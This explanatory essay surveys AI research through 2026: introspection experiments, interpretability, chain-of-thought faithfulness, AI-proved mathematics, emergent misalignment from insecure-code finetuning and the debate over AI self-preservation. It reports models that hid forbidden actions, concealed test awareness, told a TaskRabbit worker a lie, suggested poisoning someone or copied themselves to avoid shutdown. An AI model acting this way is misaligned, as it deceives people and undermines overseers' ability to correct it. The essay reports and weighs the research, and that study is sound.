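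new h = h + (strength × v)

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified the concept. The model also had to report the thought before writing anything about the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With no injection, the models Anthropic offers to the public gave no false positives in 100 trials, so lucky guesses cannot account for the 20%. But the result depended heavily on how Anthropic had trained a model. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Models trained only to predict text also had many false positives and did no better than chance overall.

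Lindsey checked whether the injection simply made the model more likely to say yes, but it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. He also considered whether the model claimed to detect a thought only as an excuse to mention the concept. When he changed the prompt so that a model with nothing to report could talk about any concept, the detection rate was still 18%. But when he left out the explanation of the experiment and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

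In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an out-of-place word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" pattern into the activations from before the answer, the model often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. So the model's reply about its intent depended partly on its earlier internal state.

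Lindsey's definition of introspection requires a model to answer correctly and to have an internal representation of its own state, such as "a thought about bread" as distinct from an urge to write "bread". He says he did not directly show that such a representation exists.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of their input. A model might therefore detect that something is abnormal, which is still useful, without detecting that the abnormality is internal.

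Other researchers repeated the injection test on two of the largest open-source models and concluded that detection does not depend on the content of the injection. They argue that a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Some of Lindsey's own results fit this explanation. When he injected random patterns at high strength, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it produced, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", had no clear connection with one another.

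*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) presents evidence on the other side. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered that no concept had been injected into the earlier part of its text, but its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work in a language model, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The mutual information between the nine injected concepts and the model's answers rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time takes about 3.17 bits, so the answers contained only about a third of the information needed.

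Derek Shiller reran several of these experiments on a wide range of models. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), he calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection. He also notes that outsiders cannot examine the activations of the most promising models, so it is up to the companies to show that those models are different. The injection experiments show that some models' reports depend on their internal states, but not yet that the models recognise those states as their own.

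### Where the field stands in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and working out how these interact. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

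One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

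*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method for translating activations into text. The method uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the principle that the second copy can succeed only if the description contains the right information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model represented a situation as a test but did not say so.

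The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Rudin similarly objected in 2023 that an explanation of a black box can be plausible but wrong. Lindsey nonetheless sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

Quanta Magazine seems not to have run a feature on this translation method or on Anthropic's long effort to break models down into components. Neither appears in the headlines or summaries of the nine articles the magazine listed under interpretability in June 2026, or of the nine most recent articles in its *Large language models* listing that November. An article on another subject could still mention them in passing.

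## What models can do, and whether they have goals

Researchers can also study a language model by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. This is easier than tracing activations, but the conclusion can depend on how they score the answers.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, the BIG-bench project tested language models of different sizes on 204 tasks. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), performance on about 5% of the tasks jumped once models reached a certain size. In one task, models had to name a film from a string of emojis. The simplest models wrote nonsense, mid-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Models with a few million parameters could not add three-digit numbers, but some with tens of billions could.

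Researchers called such abilities emergent. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic worried that harmful behaviour might emerge in the same way, and cited a test in which larger models abruptly became more socially biased. Telling the model not to rely on stereotypes made it less biased. The article also reported that when researchers turned the emoji task into multiple-choice questions, performance improved more gradually with model size, which suggests that some jumps might depend on the test.

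Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University proposed a general explanation of this kind, which Quanta Magazine covered in February 2024. The addition tests had given credit only for perfect answers, so answering 100 plus 278 with 376 scored no better than answering with −9.34. The Stanford researchers scored each digit separately and found that larger models got steadily more digits right.

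Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the first column from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the second, but going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. A graph of the second column would show a model that could hardly do the task and then suddenly could. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

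Other researchers accepted only part of this. Jason Wei of OpenAI, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with continuous measures. The calculation above shows that a jump can come from the scoring, but not that every jump does. Wei's point is compatible with it, since someone who needs a correct sum gains a great deal when the share of correct sums rises from 11% to 60%. The Stanford study does undermine the claim that nobody could have predicted the gain, because the digit scores were already rising.

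Quanta was slow to report this challenge. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) came out less than two months after the magazine's first article and nine months before its second. By then the study had won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) notes.

### Limits on multistep problems

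A year later, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) covered research on what language models might never be able to do. The article is about compositional tasks, in which a model must combine the answers to several smaller problems. In early 2023, Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They also tested it on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. GPT-4 always solved the version with two houses and two attributes each, but it solved 10% of those with four of each and none with five.

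Like the addition scores, the multiplication scores count an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If the digits were independent, 59% on a six-digit product would mean about 92% accuracy per digit, and 4% on an eight-digit product would mean about 67%. So GPT-4 did get worse, but its accuracy per digit fell less steeply than its scores. The result of Dziri's other experiment is harder to attribute to the scoring. Her team trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, and it did very well on new problems of the kinds it had practised. But it had not learned the general method, and it succeeded only 2% of the time when asked to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination missing from its training.

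Binghui Peng, then at Columbia University, looked for limits that follow from the transformer's design. To solve a compositional task such as giving the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father, a model must identify the father and then find his birth date. Peng and his colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer cannot solve such a task if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits needed to represent the questions. In December 2024, he and others proved that transformers with many layers also fail on some compositional tasks.

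These theorems still hold, but they imply much less about useful problems than the article's phrase "hard limit" suggests. They show that for any given model, some task is too large, as is true of every finite computer, but not that the tasks people care about are beyond the next model. Haotian Ye, now a doctoral student at Stanford, helped prove that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve harder problems by splitting them into smaller ones. The article mentions his proof but describes such steps as merely more sophisticated pattern matching.

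Dziri's GPT-4 scores were almost two years old when the article appeared. Six months later, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the "tipping point". Models' abilities are still uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His complaint is about reliability, which better training might improve even though Peng's theorems would still hold.

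### Do chains of thought explain the answers?

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included worked examples or told them to think step by step. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn in training to write a chain of thought without such a prompt.

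In an essay of 31 July 2026 in Quanta Magazine, John Pavlus collects evidence that a chain of thought can be unfaithful, meaning it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model that the group trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote an invalid chain and then gave the right answer. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training method encourages faithful chains. A model rewarded for correct answers can earn the reward whether or not its chain describes its computation.

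Some steps in a chain can also be unnecessary. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open-source reasoning models on mathematics questions and found that removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, but the other 40% to 70% had a larger effect, so the answers did depend on part of the text.

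In a 2024 experiment, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots have no meaning, but each one gives the network more activations to compute with before it answers. The result helps separate the benefit of writing more text from the benefit of the text's meaning.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. A model has learned from a huge number of written solutions, and the text it produces makes a similar solution more likely to come next, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory. This would explain why irrelevant text sometimes works, and why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming, where automatic checks can reward successful combinations of remembered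 steps.

Sébastien Bubeck, whose theorem on the size of networks Quanta covered in 2022, now works at OpenAI and rejects much of this criticism. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck told Pavlus that their conclusions were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

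Pavlus does not mention anyone repeating the Apple tests on newer models, so the only support for Bubeck's claim is his word. The researchers Pavlus interviewed did agree, though, that failures in smaller models may not occur in the best ones. Bubeck's reply is about accuracy, and a model can solve every puzzle and still describe its method wrongly. As evidence that OpenAI's model reasons as people do, Bubeck said that the company had released its chain of thought for the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains private, so outsiders cannot check whether the strongest models' chains are faithful.

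Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said that how much this matters depends on how a model is used. People already rely on AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures without knowing how it makes them. But where nobody can check the answer, she wants "the right answer for the right reason".

### What AI mathematics adds

Open mathematical problems are a demanding test of the retrieval hypothesis because no model can retrieve a proof that nobody has written, though it could still retrieve the parts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language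 in which a computer can check every step.

The agents relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built a solution out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they produce infinite speed. The prize problem requires the outside force that drives the fluid to be smooth. The force in the mathematicians' solution was not, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

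The article was also careful about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to solve related problems, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their work. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with its models, and the parties gave conflicting accounts. Quanta's figure of almost 5 million messages exchanged between the agents is misleading, because that total covers all the problems they attempted, according to an OpenAI statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The agents sent 2.7 million messages for Navier–Stokes.

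The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros, which are complex numbers, have real part 1/2. The quasi version is the weaker claim that their real parts are all at most some constant c below 1. If that holds, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is at most about xᶜ.

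In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University calls the implications "staggering", since most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this result. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", including techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts.

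On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Konstantin Kakaes, who writes *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, reported that the proof ran to millions of lines of Lean. Experts could not make sense of Alpöge's outline of the argument, and one wrote that only the Lean version gave a reason to take it seriously. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community had verified the proof by 25 November. Mathematicians can therefore know that a result is right before they understand why. This makes it less important that a chain of thought is faithful when the aim is to trust a proof, though it still matters for learning from one.

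The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a more modest success. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun set a record of at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. By 17 October Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had reached 32, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026). Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* expresses the hope that an AI would solve the problem through "a useful new idea". But the searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and in November Quanta presented the race as an example of AI's current limits.

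All of this loosely fits Kambhampati's hypothesis, since the Navier–Stokes and quasi-Riemann proofs combined existing ideas, but mathematicians do that too. If "approximate retrieval" includes finding a connection that experts had missed for decades, it is no longer clearly different from reasoning. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted particular failures, such as poor performance on problems whose solutions resemble nothing in the training data.

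### Malicious answers from insecure code

No test can establish what a model is trying to do as conclusively as Lean can check a proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) covers an accidental discovery by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, made mostly at the nonprofit Truthful AI. They further trained models including GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The data did not label the code as insecure.

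The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it told someone tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means departing from human values and intentions. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were clearly misaligned, compared with 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

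GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. The effect also appeared in open models. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions far more often than models trained not to refuse harmful requests, so the effect was not simply a loss of the tendency to refuse. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced malicious answers.

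Researchers at Imperial College London later trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. OpenAI's researchers think this happens partly because a model learns many personas from its original training text, and the later training strengthens an immoral one. Further training could reverse the change.

Evans said that the same model sometimes gives a nice response and sometimes a malicious one, and that the models are "not coherent", so the headline's "something evil" suggests a more stable character than the team found. Generating a wish to kill people in one sample and a polite answer in the next does not show that a model is pursuing a goal. The experiment does show that a model can generate statements of hostile aims without being instructed to, which is relevant to the essay Quanta published eight months later.

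### Stories about AI that wants to survive

In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 10 April 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that frightening accounts of AI leave out what people told the models to do. Her main example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told, about how GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied that it had a vision impairment.

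Gefter read the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person, told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's published account left out these prompts and interventions. Gefter suspects that companies exaggerate the dangers of their products because fear is good advertising.

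On 14 April, Quanta corrected the essay, which had misdescribed how people guided the model in this example. The corrected version still says that "OpenAI's researchers" gave GPT-4 its instructions, although it also says the test took place at the Alignment Research Center. Gefter's argument depends on how much humans were involved, so these mistakes matter, though they don't make Harari's version correct. GPT-4 made up the vision impairment itself, and Gefter attributes this to the many online accounts of blind people's trouble with captchas.

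Gefter also criticizes Geoffrey Hinton, who told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it did not want its developers to shut it down. She compares his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, in which people told a model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and gave it an email explaining the planned shutdown and how it might copy itself. Hinton told her that he relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. She does not describe that paragraph, so readers cannot tell whether it concerns the same test.

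Hinton replied that a model does not need to start with a survival instinct, because any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell answered that this old assumption about intelligence is wrong. Someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee, she said, does not first gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them.

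Mitchell's example shows that intelligence does not always lead to extreme behaviour. But people have many other goals that restrain them, while Apollo told the model in its prompt that nothing else mattered. Hinton's argument starts from an assigned goal, so the goal in the prompt is no objection to it. The better objection is that the email explained how to escape, so the test is weak evidence that the model worked out by itself that it needed to survive.

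Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, thinks an AI system would need a body that has to maintain itself, as a living cell does, before it could care about surviving. A cell takes in matter and energy to rebuild itself, but it must also keep a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Because it can fail at either, some things are good or bad for it. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but overheats if it works too hard, so it might ask to postpone a task. A language model has nothing similar at stake, because its existence doesn't depend on the words it produces.

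Gefter concludes from this that self-preservation cannot be a subgoal and must come first. That follows only if the goal has to involve caring. A chess program protects its king without caring about it, and a model could likewise resist shutdown because doing so helped with a task.

Gefter also describes chatbots as machines that produce statistically likely words. Kelsey Piper disputes that kind of description in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, though she is criticizing Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, not Gefter. Piper asked GPT-2, a model trained only to predict text, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented history. Current chatbots still choose likely next pieces of text, but further training has changed which pieces are likely, so they answer the question. What is common on the internet therefore only partly explains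 what they write.

Gefter writes that today's systems "show no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires". That claim is defensible if a goal requires something like Di Paolo's caring, but it is too strong as a statement about behaviour. Models in the insecure-code experiments had already made hostile statements without being prompted to, and by December 2026 AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Such behaviour weakens Gefter's conclusion that people need not fear AI systems tricking them to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to", though it does not prove that the systems want to survive. Mitchell told Gefter that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.
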